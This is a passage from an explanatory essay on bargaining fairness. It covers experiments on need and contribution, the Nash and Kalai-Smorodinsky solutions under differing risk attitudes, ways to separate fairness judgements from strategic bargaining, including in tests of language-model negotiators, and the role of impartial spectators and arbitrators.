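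How people divide a resource also depends on what happens to those who get too little. In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people in Germany to divide 1,000 logs between two others, when the logs could fully meet the need of only one. Each recipient needed the wood to prevent a life-threatening illness, avoid feeling cold, take part in social life or heat an art studio. When both recipients had chopped 500 logs, the person at risk of illness received an estimated 532 more than the one with the studio, a split of about 766/234. The person at risk of illness received about 203 more than someone who would feel cold, who in turn received about 299 more than someone who would miss social life. The person who would miss social life received about 124 more than the one with the studio.

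The studio owner is in much the same position as Dworkin's sculptor, and respondents gave the studio some weight, but less than survival. They seem to have placed the four uses of wood on a scale, without a sharp line between needs and tastes. But the story said only that harm would be more or less likely, and gave no numbers for it. Nobody can calculate a Nash or KS split for such a game until the designer attaches payoffs to the consequences.

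### Need against what people have earned

The firewood experiment also tested need against contribution. When the person at risk of illness had chopped only 200 logs and the studio owner 800, the needier person's estimated lead fell from 532 logs to about 397, which still gave them about 70% of the wood. When both people needed the wood to survive, the difference in work hardly affected the split.

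People gave earnings more weight when they divided real money with others whose need they had to infer. In *Needs vs entitlements* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2011), 391 students in Norway, Germany, Uganda and Tanzania typed out a text for 30 minutes. A random draw set their pay at 5 or 10 cents per word. Each student then proposed how to divide the joint earnings with several partners, knowing each partner's country, output and rate of pay.

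When a European student was paired with an African student, the European had earned 73% of the money on average, partly because the European students typed about three times as much. The European students gave African partners more than those partners had earned, but gave European partners less than their earnings. Cappelen and colleagues fitted a model to the choices and estimate that African partners' shares would have been almost a third smaller if need had not counted. They also predict from the model that Europeans with no money at stake would still have given more to the more productive European partners.

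The game never stated how much anyone needed, so these results can't show how great a need would justify a given transfer. Some students may also have judged a partner's need by the standard of living in the partner's own country, which would have made the African students seem less needy.

In a 2020 study by Bauer and colleagues, 200 people in Germany divided firewood between two others, A and B, after being told exactly how much each needed and had chopped. In one set of cases, A and B had each chopped 1,000 logs, but A needed more wood because of a metabolic disease. A received 58% on average if the disease was congenital and 53% if A had caused it by smoking against a doctor's advice. In the other set, both needed 1,000 logs, but the disease had kept A from chopping as much. A had contributed 28% on average and received 46% if the disease was congenital and 39% if smoking had caused it.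 A further 203 people failed the comprehension questions, so these averages cover only the half of the sample who passed.

In three of the five cases with unequal needs, an equal split of 1,000 logs each would have met both people's needs, so a judge who treats need as a threshold would have no reason to depart from it. But in the most extreme of these cases, where A needed 600 logs and B needed 100, A's estimated share was 59% if the disease was congenital. These participants seem to have responded to the ratio between the two needs.

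## Unequal attitudes to risk

Two parties can have the same contributions, outside options and needs but differ in how much they would give up to avoid a risk. That difference alone changes the split in Nash's theory, which derives utilities from choices between gambles. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how to assign these utilities. A person's best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and entering a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

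### The square-root example

Suppose the pie is 1 and neither party gets anything without a deal. A's utility is its share x, and B's is the square root of its share. For B, a quarter of the pie for certain is as good as an even chance of the whole pie, because √0.25 = 0.5. B is risk averse, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble that pays the same on average. A is risk neutral and values the same gamble at half the pie.

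If both parties were risk neutral, the frontier would be a straight line and the Nash and KS splits would coincide. B's risk aversion bends the frontier outward. Tossing a coin for the whole pie gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, while splitting the pie in half gives A 0.5 and B √0.5, or about 0.707.

When A gets x, the two utilities are x and √(1 − x). The Nash product x√(1 − x) peaks where 2(1 − x) = x, so A gets 2/3. Each party's maximum utility is 1, so KS requires x = √(1 − x), which gives A 0.618.

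| Rule | Money, A / B | Utility, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.500 / 0.707 |
| KS | 0.618 / 0.382 | 0.618 / 0.618 |
| Nash | 0.667 / 0.333 | 0.667 / 0.577 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) solutions both give the cautious party, B, less than half the pie. Starting from the equal split, moving a hundredth of the pie from B to A raises A's utility by 2% but lowers B's by only about 1%, so the Nash product rises. It keeps rising until B has a third of the pie. KS gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum utility, here 61.8%, and B reaches that with much less money than A needs.

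A difference in risk attitude separates the Nash and KS splits from an equal split of the money more than it separates them from each other. Here, Nash and KS differ by only 4.9% of the pie. If B's utility is its share raised to some other power, the gap never exceeds about 8%, whereas a hard cap can produce one of 16.7%.

### Should caution cost anything?

According to Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, all the standard models of bargaining, not just Nash and KS, predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage, unless an agreement could turn out worse than no deal. These models include Ariel Rubinstein's, in which the parties take turns making offers.

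Critics say the penalty reflects a weak bargaining position. Suppose A demands 0.6 of the pie and B insists on half. A can get 0.5 for certain by giving in, and should hold out for 0.6 only if the chance of a breakdown is below 16.7%. B can get 0.4 for certain by giving in, and should hold out for 0.5 only if that chance is below 10.6%. B therefore has more reason to concede, but A has done nothing to deserve the extra money. The people with most to fear from a breakdown are often those with no savings, so the penalty tends to leave poorer parties with less.

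The other side replies that equal money has no special standing. The solutions depend on what outcomes are worth to the parties, and the equal split gives B 71% of its maximum utility but A only 50%. On this view, A has as much right to complain about the equal split as B has about the Nash solution.

A problem with this reply is that a utility of 0.707 describes B's choices between gambles and doesn't mean that B is 71% satisfied. If it did mean that, there would be little reason to accept scale invariance. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, objects that this axiom doesn't really follow from rationality and leaves no terms for comparing one person's gain with another's.

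Caution doesn't always reduce a party's share under these solutions, though. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, point out that a more cautious party needs better terms to accept a risky agreement. Suppose A and B divide 100 lottery tickets for a single $100 prize, and each gets $25 for certain if they can't agree. The certain $25 has a utility of 0.25 for A but 0.5 for B, so it is worth 25 tickets to A and 50 to B. Nash and KS both give each party that number plus half of the remaining 25 tickets, so A gets 37.5 and B gets 62.5. An equal split would leave B no better off than with no deal.

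Compensating B for taking on a risk seems fair, so a judge could accept the 62.5 tickets. The same judge could still see no reason to give B a third of the money in the square-root example, where the agreement contains no risk. The only risk there is that talks fail, and it disappears if a judge imposes the split.

Even as a prediction, the penalty depends on how the theory represents caution. In Menahem Yaari's alternative theory, people value money in proportion to its amount, and cautious people give less weight to the chance of a good outcome. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, applied this theory to Nash's problem and found that risk aversion matters only when the outcome is random, in which case it increases a party's share.

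The standard prediction has some experimental support. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, measured participants' caution with choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery over $16 and $4. They then paired more cautious participants with less cautious ones to bargain over lottery tickets. In one game, failing to agree paid more than losing the lottery, and in the other it paid less. As predicted, the more cautious participants did better in the first game than in the second, but the effect was fairly small.

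### Dividing lottery tickets instead of money

Outside such experiments, nobody observes a bargainer's utility function, so almost any split can fit either rule. A party who settles for 38.2% of the pie against a risk-neutral opponent could be following KS with a square-root utility, or Nash with a utility equal to the share raised to the power 0.618. The party might also have accepted less because they dislike arguing. Early experimenters assumed that utility was proportional to money. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, explains that game theorists found this unpersuasive because Nash's theory attributes all individual differences to utility, and the assumption makes everyone's utility the same.

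Roth and Malouf introduced the standard remedy in 1979. The parties divide 100 lottery tickets, and each party's share of the tickets is its chance of winning its own cash prize. A party that wins nothing gets the same as it would without a deal. With only two possible payoffs, winning the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, so 40 tickets have a utility of 0.4 whatever a party's attitude to risk. The method works as long as people treat probabilities as expected utility theory assumes.

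Dividing lottery tickets instead of money makes the frontier straight, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each party half the tickets, whatever the prizes. If one party can win $20 and the other $5, half the tickets are worth $10 on average to the first and $2.50 to the second. To equalise expected money, the first party must get 20% of the tickets and the second 80%, so that each expects $4.

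In the 1979 experiment the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so the player with the smaller prize needed 75% of the lottery tickets for both to have equal expected winnings. When both players knew both prizes, that player got about 67% of the tickets on average. When each knew only their own prize, the average was close to 50/50. Another game had equal prizes but limited one player to 60% of the tickets. KS prescribes a 62.5/37.5 split there, but players who knew both prizes averaged 51/49. The 60-cent cap in the game of dividing a dollar had just as little effect, but in the lottery game the experimenters knew the players' utilities.

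In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) used the $20 and $5 prizes to find out whose knowledge mattered. They varied who knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, each knew that the other knew it, and so on. The table gives the $20 player's share first.

| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered | No deal, with common knowledge | No deal, without it |
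|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50/50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50/50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50/50 and 20/80 | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 50/50 and 20/80 | 17% | 26% |

The 20/80 split appeared only when the player with the smaller prize knew about the difference. The Nash and KS solutions are 50/50 in every row because the prizes don't change either player's utility for tickets. Talks failed most often when the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know whether the $20 player did. A $20 player who expressed doubt that the opponent's prize was only $5 might have been sincere or bluffing. Without common knowledge, the extra breakdowns cancelled out what $5 players gained from better terms.

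As in the hen games, some pairs who agreed on 50/50 may simply have halved the total. People don't try to equalise every quantity they know about. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a 1981 experiment that stated the prizes in chips with a cash value. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, still tended to divide the tickets equally, and the split changed only when players had information about money.

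A wish to be fair can't explain everything here either. Crawford reports that when only the $20 players knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment but settled for half the tickets, probably because that was the only split both sides could justify with what they knew. Roth and Schoumaker showed that experience can establish either convention. Their participants first played against a computer programmed to steer them towards an equal split of the tickets or one that equalised expected money. When they later played each other, groups with different expectations got different payoffs.

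*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) used lottery tickets and a frontier with several kinks to separate Nash from KS. Equal gains meant 4.1 tickets each, KS gave 6.8 and 3.4, and Nash gave 8.4 and 2.9. Practice games against a computer first trained each group to use one of the solutions. Two players then named their demands at the same time and received them only if the demands were compatible.

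Groups trained on the equal-gains split abandoned it over the next 40 games and moved towards the strategic equilibria, the pairs of demands where neither player could do better by changing only their own. Those equilibria lay around the Nash solution but also included the KS solution, so the experiment can't be used to choose between the two. Afterwards, the split that the typical participant called fair was close to the one their group had ended up demanding.

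### What a risk attitude could mean for a language model

A language model has nothing to spend its winnings on, so it is unclear why it would be risk-averse. A designer can specify a utility function in the prompt to test whether the model can bargain for a client with that attitude to risk, or infer one from the model's choices between gambles to look for an attitude of its own.

A stated utility function lets the designer calculate every rule's split exactly. In the square-root example, KS gives both parties a utility of 0.618, so it produces the same split as equalising utility. Doubling B's utility function separates the two rules. Out of 100 points, B then gets 17.2 under equal utility, 33.3 under Nash, 38.2 under KS and 50 under equal money. An answer of 33.3 would show only that the model maximised a product, perhaps because the prompt looked like an exercise.

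Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) instead measured models' attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offering them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a certain amount between 5 and 15. A risk-neutral agent switches to the certain amount at about 10, and one with a square-root utility switches at 5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral. If utility is a power of the payoff, GPT-4.1's risk aversion would reduce its Nash share of 100 points from 50 to about 42 against a risk-neutral opponent. With GPT-5.6, the designer would have almost no difference to work with.

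Changes in wording or in the order of the options had little or no effect on GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less stable. Its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time. A drop in the switching point from 10 to 8.5 tokens would lower its Nash share by about five points, as much as the gap between Nash and KS in the square-root example.

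Mikaelson and colleagues attribute newer models' greater stability to their habit of calculating expected values. If so, the models may be stable because they treat the choice as arithmetic, and we can't infer from that how they would act when a negotiation might fail. The test also can't distinguish caution from a belief that extra tokens are worth less, as the researchers acknowledge.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and its variability. All twelve were risk averse, though how much varied by developer. The models had to answer with a single letter, without working anything out first, which may explain some of the difference from GPT-5.6. They may also have answered cautiously, as a financial adviser would, because the choices were about investments. The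 models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of a preference could change when an option moved to another position or when the researchers added a clearly inferior one. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the target closely, so a designer who wants a cautious bargainer could train one.

Consistency within one set of choices doesn't establish a fixed attitude to risk. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models divide 100 points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, in 25 rounds with different exchange rates. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged a perfect 1.000 for consistency with maximising some utility function, and the two smaller models scored 0.953 and 0.980. Giving the models a persona, such as an occupation, didn't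 affect their consistency but did change their preferences in other games. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most models made similar decisions when they repeated the same task, but this doesn't show what they would do under a different persona.

Personas are also an unreliable way to imitate human caution. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave two OpenAI models the demographic details of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked them to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people made. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English. If a designer used these models in place of human bargainers, Nash and KS would give the models a smaller share against a risk-neutral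 party than the people would get.

Stating the utility function is more practical, if the designer checks that the model uses it. Before the negotiation, the designer can offer a model with the square-root function a choice between a 50% chance of 100 points and various certain amounts. The model should choose the gamble over a certain 20 points, but a certain 30 points over the gamble. If it gambles unless offered at least 50 points, it is ignoring the function, and its later 50/50 offers can't count as a rejection of Nash or KS.

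## Telling a fairness judgement from a bargaining move

Suppose A demands 60 points in the running example, where A could get 20 elsewhere and B nothing. A may think 60 is fair because it gives both parties a gain of 40. Or A may have no opinion about fairness and be using the outside option as a threat. Or A may just expect B to accept 60, and would have asked a more timid opponent for 70. The demand is the same in all three cases, so even a hundred repetitions of it in the same game wouldn't show which explanation is right, a difficulty economists call an identification problem.

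A's own explanation doesn't help much, because a selfish bargainer has good reason to call any demand fair. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* labels a message between language models as a fairness appeal if it uses fairness to justify a plan, whether or not the sender is sincere. It separately judges whether the appeal was perfunctory by comparing the words with what the models finally did.

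### Why the Nash solution is the hardest case

Two bargainers who care only about their own payoffs can arrive at the Nash split without any notion of fairness. In Rubinstein's model, they take turns making offers. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two reasons they would want to agree: impatience and the risk that talks break down. In both versions, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the impatience or the risk becomes negligible.

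Suppose every refusal in the running example carries a 10% risk that talks end for good, leaving A with 20 points and B with none. A party that refuses an offer has a 90% chance of making the next one, so it will accept 90% of what it would gain as the proposer. The proposer therefore gains g and the other party gains 0.9g. These gains add up to 80, so g is 42.1. A gets 62.1 points when A makes the first offer and 57.9 when B does. With a risk of 1%, A gets 60.2 or 59.8.

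Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) give a proof in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that also covers curved frontiers. If p is the risk of a breakdown, moving from A's offer to B's multiplies A's gain by 1 − p and divides B's gain by 1 − p, so both offers have the same Nash product. As p shrinks, the offers move closer together, and two points on the frontier with the same product can converge only where that product is highest. They add that such bargaining theories are only peripherally relevant to the question of what a just agreement is.

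Selfish haggling leads less naturally to the KS split. The economist Hervé Moulin devised a procedure that produces it, in which the parties bid for the right to propose first. If the winner accepts the loser's counterproposal, it takes effect with a probability equal to the winning bid. Binmore and colleagues note that it is unclear how far such an auction counts as bargaining. Self-interest provides even less basis for the proportional split, because standard bargaining theory ignores who produced the pie.

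Selfish players could also end up at about 50/50 in the running example, depending on how A comes to receive the 20 points. The calculation above assumes that A receives them when talks collapse by accident. If A gets them only by choosing to leave, and a refusal delays a deal instead of risking a collapse, deal-me-out applies and equally patient players split the pie about equally. If the instructions specify only that A gets 20 points without a deal, the designer can't predict what selfish players would do.

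### Two controlled changes

A designer can separate fairness from haggling by comparing games that differ in only one respect. In the game where A and B produce 100 points for a joint account, for example, the designer can change the history of who produced how much and keep the payoffs and the procedure fixed. Purely selfish players should agree on the same split whether A made 80 of the points or 20. Gächter and Riedl call a claim based on such a history a "moral property right", because it influences bargaining independently of anyone's legal rights.

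Hoffman and Spitzer made a similar change in their 1985 experiment on earned power, which McAdams (1998) reviews. One participant, the controller, could choose from a list of payoffs without the other's consent, but the two could earn more in total by agreeing on a different choice and sharing the money. The experimenters selected controllers by a coin toss or a simple game, and told some of them that they had "earned" the role. Without this statement, 61% of the deals were nearly equal. With it, the figure was 50% for winners of the coin toss and 32% for winners of the game. The controllers had the same power throughout, so selfish play can't explain the difference. However, participants may have inferred from the statement what behaviour the experimenters considered acceptable, without changing their minds about what was fair.

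The opposite comparison changes the procedure and keeps contributions, needs and payoffs fixed. Suppose two identical parties divide 100 points, A makes the first offer, and the total shrinks by 10% after every refusal. If the number of offers is limited, the parties get nothing when the last one is refused.

| Offers allowed | Who makes the last offer | A's share if both are selfish | A's share under all six rules |
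|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | A | 91 | 50 |
| No limit | Nobody | 52.6 | 50 |

When the game allows two offers, B can refuse the first and then claim the remaining 90 points, so A must open by offering 90. With a third offer, A again makes the final one. A party whose demands change with the number of offers is bargaining, while one who proposes 50/50 in every row is probably not. Open-ended negotiation is the most natural format but the least useful for this test, because selfish and fair play differ by less than three points.

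The cost of delay can serve the same purpose. Binmore and colleagues discuss a version in which each party pays a fixed amount for every round without agreement. If A pays one point per round and B pays two, selfish play gives A the whole pie. If A pays two and B pays one, A gets only one point, even when A moves first. Few people would call either outcome fair, so almost any fairness rule predicts that swapping the costs changes the split much less.

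The size of the smallest unit players can offer also matters. When offers must be in whole cents and each refusal shrinks the dollar by less than 1%, selfish play can produce any division. A game with 100 indivisible points and almost no pressure to agree therefore can't show whether players are selfish.

### When a selfish party uses someone else's norm

One objection is that A might demand 80 after producing 80 points only because A expects B to care about contributions. The record would then change even a selfish A's demand.

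This is a good objection to calling A fair-minded, but it doesn't show that the norm is absent. A's tactic makes sense only if B might accept less out of respect for contributions, or if both use the record to coordinate. The comparison shows that the parties are using the norm, but not that either endorses it. Two bargainers could even follow a norm that neither endorses, each wrongly believing that the other would insist on it.

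The behaviour of the party that loses under the norm is more informative. If B produced 20 points and offers A 80, B isn't citing contributions to get more. B may still fear that A will refuse anything less, but the designer can rule this out by telling B that A is a program that accepts any offer of at least one point. A selfish B would then offer one point, whatever each party contributed. The designer can test A the same way. If A demanded 80 on grounds of contribution but takes 99 from a program that accepts anything, the appeal to contribution was a bargaining move. Removing the stake altogether is a stronger test.

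### Which differences identify norms most cleanly

Contributions and needs come first because a designer can change them without changing what anyone can gain or threaten. A need qualifies only if it is part of the story and doesn't affect the payoffs, as in the matched questions about vitamins and tastes. If the need enters the payoffs through a threshold or a penalty, the selfish prediction changes too. The main weakness of both, as just discussed, is that selfish parties can use a record of contributions or a need to coordinate.

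The next test uses a cap that doesn't bind at the Nash split. Suppose the pie is 100, there are no outside options, B can get at most 60, and each refusal carries a 10% risk of breakdown. If both parties play selfishly, whoever moves first gets 52.6 points with or without the cap, because B never reaches 60. The cap would affect selfish play only if the risk exceeded one third. But it moves the KS split from 50/50 to 62.5/37.5, so a large shift towards A would suggest that the parties care about the most that each could have had.

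A cap ranks below contributions because it removes some possible payoffs, and selfish players would react to that under other procedures. If B can make a single final offer, for example, a selfish B takes 100 points without the cap and 60 with it. The cap also keeps B from opening with a demand for 90, and this may lower B's final payoff even if nobody thinks the cap makes a smaller share fair.

Differences in risk attitude are less useful for identifying fairness norms, because selfish bargaining usually gives the more cautious party a smaller share, just as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules do. A smaller share could therefore reflect either a norm or bargaining. Hardly anyone argues that people deserve more money for being willing to take risks, however, so the result suggests bargaining. The designer can check this by removing the risk of a breakdown. If fear of a breakdown caused the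 cautious party's disadvantage, it should then disappear.

Outside options come last because a demand based on them could plausibly be either a fairness judgement or a bargaining move. A selfish A uses the 20 points as a threat, while a fair-minded A may think they aren't up for division because A could have them anyway. Even a split that exactly matched Nash, KS and equal gains wouldn't show which motive was behind it.

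The order of the last two is open to dispute. An experimenter can set an outside option exactly but usually has to estimate an attitude to risk. It also helps to compare two games, one in which A receives the option after an accidental breakdown and one in which A must leave to collect it. Between the first and the second, the selfish split can move from 60/40 to 50/50, while the Nash rule, applied to the same disagreement payoffs, stays at 60/40. Outside options are therefore more useful than their place in the ranking suggests, but only if the experimenter runs both games.

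### What happens when the procedure changes

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, compared two procedures with 176 participants in Aberdeen. Pairs divided £10, and each person's outside option was 15 pence for every string of letters they had turned into numbers in the previous five minutes. Half the participants made a single secret demand at the same time as their opponent, and got their outside options if the two demands added up to more than £10. The others had two minutes to exchange open offers but could not send messages.

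The researchers measured how much a person's demand rose with their own outside option and fell with the other person's. In theory, each effect is one half, so the total is 1. The table shows their estimates of the total.

| Outside options | Secret demands | Open offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither above half the pie | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One above half the pie | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Other experiments have also found the weak response in the first row. The difference between the columns matters here because none of the six fairness rules distinguishes secret demands from open offers. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute this difference to uncertainty about what the other person will do. When two people have to name compatible demands without seeing each other's, half the pie is the safest guess. When neither option exceeded half the pie, equal splits made up 54% of agreements with secret demands and 42% with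 open offers. Some people who demanded half were presumably guessing what the other would demand.

The difference between the rows is easier to reconcile with a fairness rule, since deal-me-out predicts a total of 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. But selfish coordination also predicts an increase, because 50/50 is no longer a possible meeting point when one party would do better by leaving. In that case, only 5% of agreements with secret demands and 8% of those with open offers were equal.

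In a 1993 experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich review, Kahn and Murnighan varied several sources of power at once: the cost of delay, the risk of a breakdown, the second mover's outside option, whether a party could leave and who moved first. Behaviour shifted by 48% to 88% of the amount that selfish theory predicts, depending on the measure. People therefore respond to features that have no bearing on fairness, though less than fully selfish players would.

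*Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) changed only who could leave after a refusal. In theory, the first proposer should get much more when both parties can leave than when only the responder can. The results support this prediction with some qualification. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the parties unequal costs of delay and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. People adjusted their opening offers in response to the previous round's agreement, and the best-fitting model also included a tendency to refuse unequal offers.

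People who don't exploit an advantage aren't always being fair, because they may have misjudged where their power lies. Kamm and Houba (2015), in *A Bargaining Experiment with Asymmetric Institutions and Preferences*, had three players choose by majority vote among three options. In one version, each player's best option paid 9 points, the second best 4 and the worst nothing. The computer drew whose proposal went to a vote. Cutting the first player's chance of being drawn from a third to 10% should hardly affect that player's average payoff, because the player becomes easier for the others to win over and more useful as an ally. The third player's average should fall from 4.3 points to 2.8, even though their own chance of being drawn rises to 45%.

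Participants with the 10% chance were much more cautious than the theory predicts, and they showed no sign of learning. Kamm and Houba suggest that people equate power with the chance to make a proposal. Before treating a 50/50 offer in the two-offer game as a fairness judgement, a designer should therefore check that A understands what B can do after a refusal.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models took about three rounds on average to agree, whether the buyer or the seller made the first offer. In the theoretical benchmark, the parties agree in the first round when the buyer starts and take 1.5 rounds on average when the seller does. After accounting for delay, the models kept only about two thirds of the possible surplus. Because this is a loss in the total, the small effect of who went first looks more like a sign of poor bargaining than of a commitment to a fair division.

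### Sincere judgements that favour oneself

So far, A either believed that 60 was fair or was pretending to. But people can also sincerely believe that whatever suits them is fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which participants read that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. They were asked how much the second person should earn. Participants who were told that they had worked the ten hours answered $35.24 on average, while those who were told that the other person had worked the ten hours answered $30.29.

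Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71, which is close to the first group's average. The second group's average is almost exactly midway between that amount and equal pay of $25, as would happen if half its members chose equal pay and half chose proportional pay. When several rules are respectable, people can favour themselves by choosing among them, without misrepresenting any facts.

The facts of a dispute also leave room for bias. Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence from a road accident case and had them bargain as plaintiff and defendant over a $100,000 claim. If they didn't settle, the plaintiff received what a real judge had awarded, $30,560, which neither side knew in advance. In the 1993 version that McAdams reviews, both sides privately wrote down what they thought the judge had awarded and what settlement would be fair before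 bargaining. On average, plaintiffs' predictions were $14,527 higher than defendants', and their fair settlements were $17,709 higher. Since the other side never saw these answers, they can't have been bargaining moves.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer varied when participants learned their roles. Pairs settled 94% of the time if they learned their roles after reading the evidence, and 72% of the time if they learned them before. The two sides differed in their views of a fair settlement only if they knew their roles while reading.

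*Creating Convergence* tested a remedy with 98 business students, who were also rewarded for accurately predicting the award. In half the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 rather than $21,783. In earlier work, the researchers had found that just telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

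Knowing one's role probably has a smaller effect than the 1995 figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. Its Bayesian analysis, which weighs the new data against the original finding, favoured no effect. The bias also appears outside this court case. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found it among negotiators who faced a costly strike, and *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

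Asking the parties privately what is fair removes their motive to bluff, but not their bias towards their own side. It is better to have both parties read the case and name a fair split before a random draw assigns their roles. Exact numbers leave little room to dispute the facts, but the parties can still choose whichever division rule favours them.

### Role swaps, secret demands and beliefs

If the parties have to know their roles from the start, the designer can ask the same agent to play both sides in separate games. Suppose an agent demands 70 out of 100 as A and 55 as B. The two claims add up to 125, so the agent favours its own side. If the bias is equally strong in both roles, the agent's impartial split is midway between 70/30 and 45/55, at 57.5/42.5.

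The bias may not be equal between roles, though. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tested older OpenAI models in a buying and selling game. In English, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point as the seller but more than 26 points as the buyer, so it conceded too much in one role and took too much in the other. Averaging such results would not give a fairness judgement. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) assigned models the roles of different people in the same allocation problem. Some answers favoured the model's own character, and others sacrificed that character's interests to benefit the other people.

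Role swaps also can't identify a selfish player who ends up at the Nash split. In the game with alternating offers, such a player asks for about 60 as A and 40 as B, just like someone who thinks 60/40 is fair. The designer still has to change the history or who has the final say to tell the two players apart.

When both parties make their demands secretly and simultaneously, neither has the advantage of moving first or last, but each demand depends on a guess about what the other will demand. Any split that leaves both parties at least as well off as their outside options can then be an equilibrium. If A is certain that B will demand 40, a selfish A demands 60, whatever A thinks is fair. The designer should therefore ask each party what they expect the other to demand, and pay for accurate answers.

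These beliefs are most useful when they conflict with the demand. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will demand 40 and a 40% chance that B will demand 50. Demanding 60 gives A an average of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 points, while demanding 50 gives A 50 for certain. If A demands 60 anyway, A gives up six points on average, perhaps on principle or because A likes risk. If A is certain that B will demand 40 but demands only 50, neither selfishness nor a liking for risk can explain the choice.

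Beliefs are not independent evidence, however, because people may expect others to share their view of what is fair. In the accident case, rewarding accuracy didn't prevent biased predictions. A designer can avoid relying on A's guess by telling A the actual distribution of demands from earlier players in B's role. A can then calculate the best selfish demand, and the designer can choose a distribution that puts it far from 60.

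## Impartial spectators and arbitrators

Fairness is easier to separate from bargaining when a third person divides the points for a fixed fee and neither party can reject the result. The third person can't gain from the division and doesn't have to anticipate a rejection or an opponent's strategy, so the division reflects only their judgement about fairness.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, express this in a small model. A spectator gives one party a share y of the total and believes that m would be fair. The spectator's utility is

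−(β/2)(y − m)² − cy,

where β is the weight on fairness and c is the cost of moving money to that party. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = m − c/β. If moving money costs nothing, the spectator simply chooses m. People with a stake choose m plus something for themselves, and an experimenter can separate the two only by assuming a particular form for their utility. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, give this as a reason for using spectators.

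### Spectators, arbitrators and people who don't know their role

A spectator knows the facts, including who did what, and divides the surplus between two other people. *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow, 2009) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who described an informed observer with no stake in the outcome. The students in Vienna who judged the case of the two department heads were spectators because they didn't hear either side.

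An arbitrator hears both sides and has to settle their dispute, so he or she may also care about what the parties will accept. Suppose A's outside option is 70 and the parties may reject the ruling. An arbitrator who considers 50/50 fair must still award A at least 70, or A will reject the ruling. The award then looks like deal-me-out, although the arbitrator doesn't believe in that rule. Even if rulings are binding, an arbitrator who needs both sides' approval to be hired again has a reason not to disappoint either of them badly.

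Arbitrators may also split the difference. If A asks for 80 points and B offers A 50, the arbitrator can award A 65 without deciding who is right. Parties who expect this have a reason to exaggerate, because every ten points A adds to its demand raise the award by five. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for some salary disputes, the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers. This discourages extreme demands but reveals less about the arbitrator's own view. An arbitrator who chooses B's 50 over A's 80 could think A's fair share is anything below 65.

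A designer can test whether an arbitrator splits the difference by changing the offers while keeping the case the same. If A's demand rises from 80 to 90 and the award rises from 65 to 70, the arbitrator is responding to the offers.

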